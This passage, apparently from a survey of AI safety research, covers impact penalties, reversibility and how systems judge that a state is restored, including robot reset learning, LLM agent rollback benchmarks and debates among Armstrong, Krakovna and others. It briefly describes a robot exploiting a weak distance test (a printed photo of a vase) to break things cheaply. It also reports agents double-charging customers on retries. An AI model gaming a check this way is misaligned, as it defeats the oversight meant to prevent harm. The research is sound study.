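The sum runs over all future steps from t = 0 onward. The state after t steps is s_t, and δ is a distance function that the designer chooses. The exponential converts distance into credit. An exact copy of the target gets 1, a state at distance 0.1 gets 0.90, one at distance 1 gets 0.37, and one at distance 5 gets less than 0.01. The weights (1 − γ) · γ^t add up to 1, so R is a weighted average of the credit over the agent's whole future.

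Suppose the agent can't restore the earlier state but can reach a near-copy at a distance of 0.1 in two steps and then stay there. If it gets no credit before it arrives and γ is 0.99, the score is 0.99² × exp(−0.1), or about 0.89, so the unreachability penalty is 0.11 instead of 1.

Exact reachability is the special case in which δ is 0 when the two states are identical and infinite otherwise. The agent then gets no credit until it reaches y at step N and full credit from then on. The weights from step N onwards add up to γ^N, which is the original formula. Krakovna and colleagues also prove that as γ approaches 1, the score approaches the highest expected long-run credit the agent can maintain, provided that this credit converges.

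The proof that the two formulas agree assumes that the agent stays in the target state once it arrives, but often it can't. If the agent reaches a state after three steps and has to leave it one step later, as it would on a moving belt, the original reachability is 0.97 but the similarity-based version is only 0.0097. If a fan cycles through four positions, each exact state recurs every fourth step, so the score is only about 0.25 even if the agent waits beside the fan forever. To avoid this, the designer has to choose a δ that doesn't depend on the fan's position.

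If the agent can stay put, graded credit can fix the unreachability penalty's failure in Box. After pushing the box to the right, the agent needs four moves to walk round it and a fifth to push it back. This leaves the agent two squares from where it started, one across and one down. Suppose δ adds 1 for each square the box is out of place and 0.05 for each square the agent is. The starting state then has a reachability of about 0.88 after the push to the right and 0.37 after the push into the corner. The penalties are 0.12 and 0.63, whereas both were 1 under exact reachability.

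This success depends on the weights. If the box and the agent both count 1 per square, then after the push to the right the agent gets closer to the earlier state by leaving the box one square out of place and walking back to its own starting square. The distance is then 1, the same as when the box is in the corner. Both pushes therefore get a penalty of 0.63, which again gives the agent no reason to avoid the corner.

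Graded credit also works with relative reachability. In the room with the vase and the air, let the distance δ be 0 between states that differ only in their air, and D between a state with an intact vase and one with a broken vase. With no discounting, the penalty is 0 for the careful walk and (1 − exp(−D))/2 for the careless one, which is 0.32 when D is 1 and almost 0.5 when D is 5. An infinite D gives the same result as merging the states, so a merging map amounts to a distance that is zero inside each group and infinite between groups.

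### Choosing the distance

In that calculation, δ already ignored the air. A designer who wanted to avoid choosing what to ignore might try to measure distance from the positions of all the particles.

Adding up the displacements brings back the original problem. If the 1.25 × 10²⁷ molecules in the room each end up 2.8 metres from where they would have been, δ is 3.5 × 10²⁷ and the credit is indistinguishable from zero. Scaling the displacements down hardly helps, because even if each molecule contributed only 10⁻²⁰ to the total, δ would be more than twelve million.

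Averaging the displacement keeps δ to a reasonable size, but the air still affects it far more than the vase does, as it did when mass was multiplied by distance. A one-kilogram ceramic vase has about 3 × 10²⁵ atoms, or 2% of the particles in the room. If it falls one metre and breaks, the average displacement rises from about 2.73 metres to 2.76. The penalty is 0.935 for the careful walk and 0.937 for the careless one. β would have to be above 600 for this difference to outweigh one extra unit of reward, and the robot would then stop walking.

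Part of the trouble comes from tracking individual molecules. Nitrogen molecules are interchangeable, so δ could pair each molecule in the earlier state with one of the same kind in the present state, choosing the pairs that minimize the total distance. Neighbouring air molecules are about three nanometres apart, so the air's average displacement falls from metres to a few nanometres. After the careless walk, the vase's atoms have still moved a metre. The penalty is now practically zero for the careful walk and about 0.02 for the careless one, so the robot goes around the vase if β is above 50.

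This is an improvement, and it uses no information about what people want. But it works for the vase because a falling vase moves a lot of matter. Wiping a hard disk leaves almost every atom where it was. Gas that kills a sleeping person barely moves the body's atoms, while tipping a bag of sand off a balcony moves far more matter much further. A penalty based on this distance would be higher for the sand than for the gas.

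The alternative is to compute δ from features such as the condition of the vase, the contents of the disk and whether everyone is alive. The designer then has to list the features and choose their weights, and in Box those weights determined whether the penalty worked.

The formula also takes the maximum over all policies, so it gives credit for exploiting any weakness in δ. If δ compares camera images, a printed photograph of the vase, put where the vase stood, may earn almost full credit. The formula then counts the earlier state as reachable for a robot that can print such a photograph, so the robot can break the vase for almost no penalty. It doesn't have to print the photograph, because reachability depends only on what the robot could do.

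## How working systems judge that a state has been restored

Printing a photograph of the vase would work because the robot only has to pass a test for being back in the earlier state. Engineers who build systems that undo their own actions also have to write such a test, even though most of them wanted faster learning or fewer failed tasks rather than low impact. Every test ignores some differences between the earlier state and the restored one.

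### Robots that reset their own workspace

A robot learning by trial and error usually starts each attempt from the same position, so a person often has to put everything back in between. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained a robot to do this itself. Its forward policy attempts the task, and its reset policy earns reward for reaching states like those in which attempts begin.

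Before each action of the forward policy, the program estimates how much reward the reset policy would earn after that action. If the estimate is below a chosen minimum, the program cancels the action and the reset policy takes over. When a successful reset earns 1 and anything else earns 0, the program is estimating the probability of getting back. This estimate is much like the reachability of the starting state, except that it depends on what the robot has learned so far and not on the best possible policy.

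If a set number of resets in a row fail, the program calls for a manual reset. In three of the simulated tasks, Eysenbach and colleagues used a formula to score each state from 0 to 1 and counted anything above 0.7 as reset. For an arm that pushes a puck, the formula combines the puck's distance from its starting point, the arm's distance from the puck and a penalty on the arm's movements. The puck therefore doesn't have to return to exactly the same spot and can face any direction, and on a real table a scratch would not affect the score.

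In the puck task, the robot eventually earned as much reward as one trained with a manual reset after every attempt. It needed half as many manual resets but learned somewhat more slowly. A simulated runner on a cliff needed about a tenth as many manual resets and also earned more reward, because it spent less time stuck at the bottom. These counts depend partly on the threshold of 0.7. If it were lower, more final positions would pass as successful resets, and the program would request manual resets less often even if the robot behaved no better.

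All the experiments took place in simulation, where the program can read the state directly. A real robot would have to judge from noisy sensors whether it was back at the start. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that the robot has left no trace if nobody can distinguish the state before the attempt from the state after the reset. By that standard, a robot that compares the two states with a worse camera would be judged to leave fewer traces. They also note that their method treats all manual resets as equally bad, although breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach.

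Later methods required far fewer human interventions. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning via Subgoal Curricula* reports a thousandfold reduction compared with resetting after every attempt, again in simulation. Researchers are still building benchmarks for this kind of learning, such as *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026).

### Learning from the order of events

*There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to detect irreversible actions without a formula for the starting state. It relies on the order of events being easier to tell when a change is hard to reverse. Someone shown photographs of a vase intact and in pieces can easily tell which came first, but could only guess with photographs of a robot at opposite ends of a room, because the robot moves both ways.

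One method trains a neural network to predict which of two shuffled observations from the same run came first. If the network predicts with enough confidence that x comes before y, the method treats going from x to y as irreversible. A designer sets the confidence required and the largest number of steps allowed between the two observations during training.

Grinsztajn and colleagues prove that if an action takes the agent from x to y, the probability that x comes after y, when both occur in a run, is at least half the probability that the agent returns to x. The bound is half because an agent that goes back and forth between x and y forever sees x after y only about half the time. If x comes after y in only 1% of cases, the agent's chance of returning is at most 2%.

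This applies only to the policy that produced the runs. An agent that always visits the kitchen before the hall produces a perfectly predictable order, even though it could walk back at any time. Grinsztajn and colleagues therefore assume that the agent's policy keeps changing and includes some randomness. If the agent takes every available action with probability at least ρ, and it can undo a given action within K steps, then the reverse order has probability at least ρ^K/2.

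That guarantee weakens quickly as actions take more moves to undo. In one position the paper shows from Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle, undoing a single push takes at least 17 moves. With ρ at 0.1, the reverse order might have a probability as low as 5 × 10⁻¹⁸, which no network could distinguish from zero. In practice, the method relies on the network generalising from easier cases. Grinsztajn and colleagues report that it did so accurately in Sokoban, including for pushes that are hard to undo.

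They used the estimates in two ways. The first was to subtract a penalty from the reward when a step seemed hard to reverse. With this penalty, a standard learning agent consistently solved all 1,000 levels in a Sokoban set and did better than the same agent without it. In Cartpole, where an agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright, an agent trained on the penalty alone, with no task reward, still reached the maximum score of 200 steps, because a falling pole is hard to recover.

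The other use is to block any action whose estimated reversibility is too low and make the agent choose again. In a version of Cartpole lasting up to 50,000 steps, an agent that chose at random among the remaining actions seemed able to keep the pole up indefinitely. Two trained agents without the filter managed at most 1,152 and 2,801 steps. The network that estimated reversibility had learned from random runs that lasted only 20 steps on average. In a gridworld where walking on grass spoils it, the filter kept an agent off the grass throughout training, but the agent learned more slowly.

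The pole's angle and speed vary continuously, so the exact same state almost never recurs. The method works because the network gives similar outputs for similar observations. Which observations count as the same depends on which differences the network learned to ignore, not on a rule that someone wrote down.

This method fails if the network can read a clock on the wall, because it can then order any two observations, and every action looks irreversible, including standing still. The penalty is then at its maximum whatever the robot does, as it was when the state included the air. The opposite error occurs if a cleaner replaces broken vases during the run. The network then often sees an intact vase after a broken one, so breaking a vase looks reversible, although the robot can't mend it.

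*When to Ask for Help* (2022) trained a classifier to detect whether the agent's current state was already irreversible. *Learning to Undo* (2025) argues that the 2021 method looks only a fixed number of steps ahead and uses a single threshold, which needs retuning for each environment. It replaces the network's prediction of temporal order with a running estimate of how often the agent returns to a state within K steps, which still requires a rule for deciding what counts as a return. It also adds an explicit rollback operation.

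### Files, memory and other people's edits

A program can restore a disk to its exact earlier state, which the robot couldn't do with the air. A disk holds a finite number of bits, and the program can copy them all without changing them and write them back later. This matters for agents built on language models because they act by calling software tools such as file editors, databases and payment services.

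*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets such an agent return to an earlier point when it gets stuck. The system restores the files in the agent's working folder and the agent's record of the task, then adds a note on what went wrong. On 82 long engineering tasks, the success rate of an agent using GPT-5.4 rose from 62.2% to 87.8%. When the system restored the record but not the files, the rate was 43.9%, lower than without rewinding, probably because the record no longer matched the files.

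Even within one computer, a snapshot can be incomplete. *DeltaBox* (2026) points out that running programs keep their own copies of data in memory. If only the files are restored, a program may still be working with contents that no longer exist on disk. *Revisable by Design* (2026) explicitly excludes the time and computation an agent has used from its state, since no rollback can recover them.

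Whether a test compares contents or behaviour can change its result, as one run described by Zhuang and colleagues shows. An agent working without rewinding had to repair a library for astronomical images and leave six deliberately faulty test files unchanged. It accidentally overwrote them with valid images, then made new faulty files to replace them. The library rejected the new files as it had the originals, but the agent still failed because the contents differed.

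Other tests do compare behaviour. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) runs the same scripted actions in five restored copies of an environment and in one uninterrupted run. All six must finish in the same state with the same score. The test misses any difference that is outside the compared state and doesn't affect the scripted actions.

*Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) tests whether a modified agent has gone back to its original behaviour. Two runs of the same agent never agree perfectly, so the test allows a difference of up to 0.05, or one task in 20. Agents restored from a saved copy passed. When the old instructions were unavailable and a model had to write the reversal, the original behaviour did not come back. An agent that passes could still behave differently in rare situations, or in ones the tasks don't cover.

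In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) specify which differences they ignore when checking whether a state has been restored. For Git, which programmers use to record versions of their files, they compare the latest version, the files and any markers of an unfinished merge, but not Git's log of past operations. For a database, they compare the tables and rows, but not their arrangement in the file on disk.

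One of their results depended on what this list included. They had an agent save a new version in the middle of a merge and then undo it with the documented command. The files and version history came back but the merge markers didn't, so they counted the undo as a failure. If the list had left out the markers, the same undo would have counted as exact.

They also tested what happens when a colleague edits a file after the agent does. Each row of the table covers four test files.

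| Colleague's later edit | Put back the whole saved file | Put it back only if nobody has edited it since | Remove the agent's edit by merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Restores the file | Restores the file | Restores the file |
| In another paragraph | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file alone | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the colleague's |
| On the same line | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |

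Restoring the exact earlier state can be the wrong goal even when it is possible. Putting back the whole file passes a byte-for-byte test against the earlier state, but an exact match to that state erases the colleague's work. This test uses the starting state as its baseline, the same baseline that caused interference in the sushi restaurant. The merge is instead meant to produce the inaction baseline, which is the file as it would be without the agent's edit.

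### Web pages that look the same

An agent using a website can't copy the site's server, so it has to judge from the page whether an earlier state has been restored. *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes temporary state, such as scrolling and open menus, from persistent state, such as data on the server. To go back, its agent opens a second browser tab and repeats its earlier steps there, comparing the page with a stored snapshot before each step. If they don't match, it abandons the attempt and leaves the main tab alone.

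The comparison can't detect a change on the server that doesn't show on the page. Dihan and colleagues therefore also watch the browser's network traffic for types of request that usually change data. After such a request, the agent discards all its earlier states and treats the current one as a new starting point. With GPT-4o, the system completed 54.6% of the tasks in WebArena, a standard benchmark, but this figure doesn't measure how often a page that looked restored really was.

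*SynWeaver* (2026) uses a looser comparison, which finds more matches. It first checks that two pages have the same address, then compares the text descriptions of their contents line by line with all digits removed. Removing digits presumably stops clocks and counters from making every page look new, but it also means that a bank balance of 900 matches one of 100 at this stage.

*Step-Aligned Script Generation with Verification and Recovery for Web Automation Testing* (2026) states that its agent restores only an "observationally equivalent" state. The agent needed to backtrack in about a third of 643 tasks. Backtracking succeeded 90% of the time after scrolling and 88% of the time after clicks that only opened menus or moved between pages. The paper also notes that some changes on the server cannot be reversed with a short sequence of clicks, and that a form may be in a different condition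 when the agent returns to it.

### Messages and payments

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent must have permission to write it back without anyone else's help, and nobody outside may have seen or acted on the change. A perfect backup meets only the first condition. The third is needed because deleting a message from the sender's computer doesn't remove it from the recipient's memory.

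Researchers sorted 536 tools that agents can use by how well their effects can be undone. Of the 203 that change anything, they classed 31 as restorable and 115 as irreversible. These labels are drafts. When one of the researchers reviewed 148 of the tools with help from an AI system, only about half of his ratings matched the draft labels. Many of the differences came from assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it.

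A test that looks only at the final state can also miss an action that happened twice. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on tasks such as renewing a subscription. In some runs, the server took the payment but its confirmation got lost, so an agent that simply tried again charged the customer twice. A check that the subscription was active would still pass, but *UndoBench* also checks which actions took effect on the server.

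The agents, which used two small Llama models, completed 83.5% of fault-free runs. When the same tasks included a lost confirmation, they succeeded in only 46.7% of the cases they had otherwise managed. Agents that just retried caused duplicates in 53.3% of trials. Giving each request a unique key raised recovery in two payment tasks from 40% and 65% to 100%. The key lets the server ignore repeated requests, which prevents a second charge but doesn't reverse the first.

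Another approach is to hold back a message or payment until the agent's plan has passed its checks. *Atomix* (2026) did this with irreversible messages and released all 500 valid ones and none of the 500 invalid ones. *Cordon* (2026) uses a similar delay and stops treating an outside effect as recoverable once the effect is released. Neither can help if the agent needs a reply to the held message before it can continue. *Agent libOS* (2026) reviews such systems and finds that their guarantees about outside effects either depend on specific mechanisms like these or exclude outside calls altogether.

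Once an effect has left the system, the remaining option is compensation, a further action that makes up for the first. *SagaLLM* (2025) plans these actions in advance and calls them "semantic inverse operations". *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) objects that SagaLLM relies on a language model to find the right compensating action, and the model may make one up.

The usual compensation for a mistaken payment is a refund, which restores the customer's balance but leaves two extra entries on the bank statement, and the customer has still been without the money for a few days. The refund therefore restores the earlier state if that state includes only the balance, but not if it also includes the statement. Waghmare and Sufi class such an action as compensable rather than restorable, and only if the party on whose authority the agent acts accepts the remaining difference.

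## Whether human preferences must choose the representation

The designer of an impact penalty has to decide in advance which differences matter, whereas a payment system can ask the customer whether a refund makes up for a mistaken charge. The dispute is over whether the designer can choose those differences without any information about what people want.

### The bucket and the pool

Stuart Armstrong thinks human preferences don't have to choose the representation. *Reversible changes* (2019) describes a robot that has to reach the far side of a shallow pool. In front of the pool is a bucket of water whose salts differ slightly from the pool's. The robot would get across fastest by going straight ahead, kicking the bucket into the pool on the way.

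Whether the robot can undo spilling a bucket of water into a pool depends on what matters about the water. If only the amount matters, the robot can refill the bucket from the pool. If somebody balanced the salts for an industrial process, restoring that balance takes a lot of difficult work. And if the water comes from the last bath a woman's husband took before he died, she may want the same molecules back. With 10 litres in the bucket and 20,000 in the pool, a refilled bucket would contain about five millilitres of the original water once the pool had mixed.

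Suppose that refilling the bucket takes 5 steps and rebuilding the salt mixture takes 200. With γ at 0.99, the unreachability penalty for kicking the bucket is 0.05 if the state records only the amount of water and 0.87 if it also records the salts. The penalty is practically 1 if the state records whether the original water is in the bucket. If β is 10 and the shortcut is worth 2 units of reward, the robot kicks the bucket only when the state records just the amount. Even the widow doesn't need the state to include the exact microstate, since she wouldn't mind the water sloshing.

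Armstrong's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Taken literally, almost every action is irreversible, so a usable measure has to treat some later states as close enough to the earlier one.
2. Whether a refilled bucket is close enough depends on why somebody wants the water, and the bucket and pool can be physically the same whatever the reason.
3. A measure with no information about human preferences gives physically identical cases the same penalty.
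4. No single rule for the bucket suits every case, because kicking it is sometimes wrong, sometimes acceptable and sometimes necessary.
5. A usable measure therefore needs some information about human preferences.

Armstrong added a note to his post to rule out having the robot always go around the bucket as a precaution. Any action could do huge and irreparable harm by some possible standard, since somebody might treasure the pattern of dust on the floor. A robot with a rule against every such action would never do anything. Strictly, even standing still would break the rule, because somebody might badly need the bucket moved.

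The argument is most vulnerable in its claim that the cases are physically the same. The bucket and the pool may be the same in each case, but their surroundings differ. In one case a factory needs the water, and in another a widow remembers the bath. A measure that included enough of the surroundings could tell these cases apart, but it would still need a way to pick out, from countless physical differences, the ones that make the water worth keeping.

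### Weights on the penalty and on states

Krakovna, commenting on Armstrong's post, suggested two ways for a penalty to handle the bucket. One is to adjust β. If the robot is going to put out a fire at the other end of the pool, the designer sets β low so that the robot kicks the bucket. Armstrong agreed that this represents how much the water matters compared with the goal. But β applies to everything the robot might damage, so lowering it for the fire also reduces the penalty for trampling a garden on the way. Somebody still has to judge how much the fire matters, and at any given β, the bathwater and plain water carry the same penalty.

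Krakovna's other suggestion, which also appears in her work on relative reachability, was to give some states or reward functions more weight than others. Losing the bathwater could then count for more than losing a bucketful from the tap. This makes the use of human preferences explicit, but weights on states can't fix a representation that is too fine. In the example of the vase and the air, the careful and careless walks make the same states unreachable, so their penalties are equal whatever the weights. Weights don't help until the designer merges states that differ only in their air, or replaces single states with goals such as "having an intact vase".

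Krakovna thinks an impact measure may include human preferences, as long as it needs less human input than learning people's values in general, and she didn't claim that her suggestions kept preferences out. In 2021 she said on the AXRP podcast that a measure probably can't be both useful and value-agnostic, and credited the point to Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher. Shah had argued in 2019 that it is hard for an impact measure to be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe, and still let the agent do useful work.

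On the podcast, she also said that the representation should be as coarse as possible while still capturing every difference that affects the human reward function. If people prefer green vases to red ones, the state has to record a vase's colour but can leave out the positions of its molecules. But to apply this rule, a designer must already know which differences affect what people want.

Krakovna hoped that a household robot would learn suitable features from the tasks people gave it, and that designers could then define the penalty over those features. She hadn't tried this. Such a robot would probably learn to recognise buckets, but fetching and carrying wouldn't teach it to distinguish one man's bathwater from any other water.

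Another commenter on the bucket example observed that nobody can make a system care about salt levels if it doesn't track them. Choosing what the system tracks therefore rules out some preferences, which makes it a partial choice of preferences. Armstrong replied that this was his argument.

### Quantities that predict the future

Donald Hobson, who also commented on the post, tried to define "similar enough" without referring to people. Some quantities remain useful for prediction, such as the average speed of the grains in a shaken box of sand or the positions of the largest bodies in a solar system. Others quickly become useless. In Hobson's example, a code made by scrambling together the positions of all the objects in the system, rounded to the nearest nanometre, supports no useful prediction a second later.

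His test would use only the quantities that predict well. The robot has an hour to act, then another hour in which it could reverse the action. The action counts as reversible if, in the second hour, the robot could bring all these quantities close to what they would have been had it done nothing.

Hobson showed how this could distinguish between two identical buckets of water. Someone will later tip one into a swimming pool and the other into a nuclear reactor, which will explode if the salts are wrong. The test includes the level of radiation in the atmosphere because it helps to predict many other things. So, even without information about whether people dislike explosions, the robot counts replacing the water meant for the reactor with pool water as irreversible, but not replacing the water meant for the pool.

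Armstrong answered that Hobson was describing something like entropy, and that people's ideas of an acceptable substitute don't match entropy. Someone who just needs a liquid of any kind would accept purple-tinted alcohol in the bucket, but for the widow any change to the contents is irreversible.

The test does seem to fail on the bathwater. A refill restores the volume, the temperature and, nearly enough, the salts. If the widow never finds out, hardly anything that happens afterwards will differ, so the test counts the robot's action as reversible. The test can also be too strict. Hobson notes that a rock's crystal structure is a good guide to its structure a year later, so the test would include it. Crushing a pebble would then count as just as irreversible as crushing a gravestone.

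He also offered two simpler rules. The first is that the robot's action and its reversal shouldn't make a difference worth tracking in the robot's model of the world. But whether a difference is worth tracking depends on the purpose. A vase that doesn't affect the robot's task isn't worth tracking for that task, but if the purpose is whatever the people in the room want, the rule depends on human preferences again.

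The second rule forbids the robot to affect large amounts of energy in a way it can predict. The robot could reshuffle a shuffled pack of cards, but it couldn't steer a hurricane with a small, calculated movement. The rule can be stated without referring to anyone's purposes, but energy is a poor guide to importance. A kettle uses two or three kilowatts, while a living person gives off about a tenth of a kilowatt. Hobson called his scheme a rough sketch and said he wouldn't be surprised if something like it worked, or if nothing did.

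The commenter michaelcohen thought that the resources needed to replace the water might distinguish the cases, at least under attainable utility. The particular atoms don't matter for most possible goals, so the loss is roughly the resources needed to make the same mixture again. An industrial mixture that is hard to make would then get a higher penalty than plain water, without any information about preferences. But bathwater is easy to imitate, so the widow's bucket would get the same low penalty as plain water.

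### What an undisturbed room reveals

If the measure needs preferences, a robot may be able to infer some of them without asking anyone. People have usually been living in a room before the robot arrives, so its state is evidence of what they care about. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019).

Suppose Alice, who lives in the room, has two equally good routes across it, one of which goes through a vase. If she didn't care about the vase, she would take the route through it half the time, and the vase would have about a one in a thousand chance of surviving ten crossings. If it is still intact after ten crossings, that suggests she has been avoiding it.

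The method describes each state s by a list of features f(s), such as the number of broken vases, and assumes that Alice's reward is a weighted sum of them, θ · f(s). It also assumes that she chooses well but not perfectly. The probability that she takes an action grows exponentially with its long-run value to her, so she rarely makes a costly mistake but acts almost at random when little is at stake. For any set of weights θ, a program can then calculate how likely she was to leave the room as the robot finds it:

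p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(past | θ)

Here s₀ is the robot's starting state, and the sum runs over every possible T-step past that ends in s₀. The program searches for the weights that best explain s₀. The robot then maximises the inferred reward plus λ times the reward its designer specified, where λ sets the balance between the two.

In gridworlds, Shah and colleagues compared this method with undiscounted relative reachability and with a penalty on any change in the features. They tuned each method's weight relative to the specified reward separately. The table shows the results when the program was given Alice's starting location.

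| What the robot should do | Penalty on changed features | Relative reachability | Inference from the starting state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a vase on its route | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Avoid breaking a moving toy train | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Pick apples with no specified reward | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Keep the train supplied with batteries, with a reward for this | Succeeds only if the penalty is small | Succeeds only if the penalty is small | Succeeds |
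| Keep the train supplied with batteries, with no reward for this | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Avoid a vase that Alice never had reason to go near | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

Relative reachability fails in the battery example because nobody replaces the batteries. Using one is therefore irreversible, and the penalty counts it as damage. The inference method starts from a room where one battery is gone and the train is running, and infers that Alice wants the train to run. It also infers that she dislikes batteries, because the evidence hardly distinguishes the two preferences.

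The train's position, like the arrangement of air molecules, changes all the time. The program gave no weight to any particular train position because none helped to explain s₀, and it would presumably give no weight to any particular arrangement of the molecules for the same reason. When the robot was instead penalized for changing features, it immediately broke the train to keep it in one place.

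Krakovna regards the inferred weights as an impact measure that takes in preferences without human input. The weights do not need human input, but Shah and colleagues wrote the features by hand. They also gave the program the rules by which the environment changes, and they describe both assumptions as unrealistic. If the features cover only how full the bucket is, no evidence can lead the program to protect the bathwater.

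A commenter on the bucket example pointed out that people use similar clues themselves, since few would leave something precious unattended in a cheap container where others walk. But such clues can mislead, and they take time to build up. Suppose that one bucket owner in ten cares about the water, that nobody empties the bucket if the owner cares, and that someone empties it with a probability of 5% each day if the owner doesn't. If the bucket is still full after 60 days, the probability that its owner cares has risen from 10% to 71%. If the husband took his last bath yesterday, the bucket has been full for only one day, and the probability is still below 11%.

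In the failed test, the distant vase had survived only because Alice had no reason to go near it. When the program wasn't given her starting position, it considered pasts in which she would have had to walk around the vase, and the robot then avoided it. Overestimating the length of the past still lets the program infer what to leave alone, but makes it worse at inferring tasks, because collecting only two apples in a hundred steps would imply that Alice didn't want them much.

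Shah and colleagues also point out that people want oxygen in the atmosphere, but it is there despite what they do, so the method would not infer this preference. A robot that relied on the method could correctly ignore how the air is arranged, but it could also make the mistake of ignoring whether people can breathe it.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) interprets the state of a room as a choice people made implicitly. If a robot finds an untrodden carpet beside a paved path, it can infer that people avoided walking on it. This inference would fail if somebody had laid the carpet that morning.

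To find the features as well as the weights, michaelcohen proposed looking for high-level features that people seem to be optimising in some simple way, then penalising the robot for irreversible changes to them. He didn't say how to find such features.

### States defined by goals

Research on animal learning offers Armstrong some support. Amir, Niv and Langdon (2024), in *States as goal-directed concepts*, argue that an agent's goals determine its states. For example, a hungry person sorts objects by whether they are edible, while a cold person sorts the same objects by whether they give heat.

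In their theory, an experience is a sequence of observations and actions, and a goal is a preference ordering over probability distributions of experiences. Two distributions belong to the same state if the agent is indifferent between them. The same experience can therefore lead to different states under different goals. Refilling the bucket restores the earlier state for somebody who just needs water, but not for the widow.

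Amir and colleagues tried this on data from rats that smelled an odour and then poked their noses into one of two wells for sugar water. For each rat, they fitted a goal made of three weights, on larger amounts, shorter delays and the right-hand well. The weights on amount and delay were significantly larger than those fitted to simulated rats that chose at random, but the weight on the right-hand well was not. This shows that researchers can recover part of an animal's goal, and a set of states with it, from behaviour, but not that states must come from goals. As in Alice's room, the researchers had chosen the features in advance, and the theory takes the possible observations and actions as given.

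An impact penalty based on this definition would depend on whose goal it used. If the goal is the robot's task, states with intact and broken vases can merge, as they do under bisimulation. If the goal is everything the owner wants, the robot can break the vase and leave money on the table, and the room counts as being back in its earlier state if the owner is indifferent between the vase and the money. Krakovna's rule has the same consequence if "as coarse as possible" means merging all states that people value equally.

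### Whether a representation needs less input than values

In 2019 Turner asked other researchers on LessWrong why they were pessimistic about impact measures. The contributor Vaniver replied that people's values must heavily shape a system's *ontology*, the list of things it takes the world to contain, before a measure over states means anything. Vaniver said that relative reachability had made this clear.

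Vaniver suggested that designers could ask people how different two situations are, rather than which is better, and train the system's ontology on the answers. But Vaniver doubted that this would remove the main obstacles to teaching a machine human values.

Because running any important computer has butterfly effects, Filan thought the representation would have to be very close to the one people use to judge outcomes. He suspected that finding one would take about as much human input as learning values directly, in which case designers could use the values and drop the impact measure. He called this more of an impression than a belief, and noted that some competent people disagreed.

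Krakovna was also unsure that an impact measure would need less input. She told AXRP that a separate measure might still be worth having, because a reward function would be easier for people to interpret if one part explicitly covered low impact.

Armstrong's conclusion is milder than Filan's. He thinks an impact measure needs some human preferences but not all of them, because people with very different values can agree on what counts as low impact. Suppose one owner of a vase wants it red and the other wants it blue. Both would care if a robot repainted it, so a state representation that includes the colour works for both.

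Defining states by indifference records which outcomes differ in value but not which of them are better. If ten outcomes all differ in value, there are 3,628,800 ways to rank them, and every ranking gives the same ten states. Two people with exactly opposite preferences could therefore share a representation.

This doesn't make the representation easier to learn. A designer who asks only "same or different?" has to ask about all 45 pairs to establish that ten outcomes all differ, while one who asks "which is better?" can always rank them with 22 well-chosen questions. Asking about features such as colour reduces the work of learning the representation, but it also reduces the work of learning values. Filan may therefore be right about the amount of input, even if Armstrong is right that people would find the representation easier to agree on.

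*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes a related argument that AI systems in general should be aligned with standards suited to their social roles instead of with anyone's preferences. Everyone with a stake in a system would negotiate its standards, which could limit harm even among people whose values differ. Because the proposal replaces preferences as the target, it doesn't show that part of people's preferences is enough. But it also assumes that people can agree about harm while disagreeing about values.

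Agreement is harder to use when only one person cares about a distinction. Most people would accept a representation that leaves out whose bath the water came from, but it would omit something that matters to the widow. The robot could ask whose bucket it is before kicking it, or a designer could include every distinction that anybody cares about. With enough people, though, almost any action would permanently change something in the designer's representation, and the penalty would come close to saturating again.

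## Whether attainable utility avoids the problem

Every measure discussed so far needs a rule for when two states count as different. Turner thinks research on impact went wrong by asking for one. His alternative compares how well the agent could do at a set of other tasks if it acts with how well it could do if it does nothing. If stirring the air makes none of those tasks easier or harder, the arrangement of the air adds nothing to the penalty. Krakovna replies that this depends on which tasks the designer chooses.

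### Rewards in place of states

The *attainable utility* of a reward function is the most reward the agent could expect to collect for it from where it stands. Turner and colleagues have the designer supply a list of *auxiliary reward functions*, separate from the task, and penalise the agent for changing how well it could do on them. The method's name is attainable utility preservation. The agent's reward at each step becomes

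r(s, a) − β · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, no-op)

Qᵢ(s, a) is the discounted reward the agent would collect under the i-th auxiliary function if it took action a in state s and then acted optimally for that function alone. The numerator adds up the absolute differences between these values and the corresponding values for a no-op. Dividing by the denominator keeps the penalty the same if all the auxiliary rewards are doubled.

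Suppose a robot on its charger has two auxiliary reward functions. One gives a reward of 1 for every step the vase is intact, and the other gives 1 for every step the robot is on the charger. With γ at 0.99, each has a value of 100 if the robot does nothing, so the sum in the denominator is 200. Stepping off the charger reduces the charger value by about 1, because the robot could step straight back, so the fraction is 0.005. Breaking the vase with its arm reduces the vase value by 99, so the fraction is 0.495. With β at 10, the penalties are 0.05 and 4.95.

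Relative reachability is a special case of this method. For each state, the designer uses an auxiliary function that gives a reward of 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, and caps its value at 1. If the program applies the cap at every update, the function for a state k steps away has value γ^k, which is that state's reachability. The designer counts only decreases in these values relative to the inaction baseline.

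Using a short list of functions instead of this long one saves a lot of computing. A warehouse with 155,040 states has about 24 billion pairs of states, but thirty auxiliary functions need only 4.7 million state values. In their gridworlds, Turner and colleagues used thirty functions that gave every state a random reward between 0 and 1. Five such functions were enough to stop the agent from pushing a box into a corner. If the values of different reward functions were unrelated, we would expect the agent to need an enormous number of functions before one happened to resemble "don't have side effects". Turner and colleagues therefore took the result as support for their intuition that these values tend to rise and fall together.

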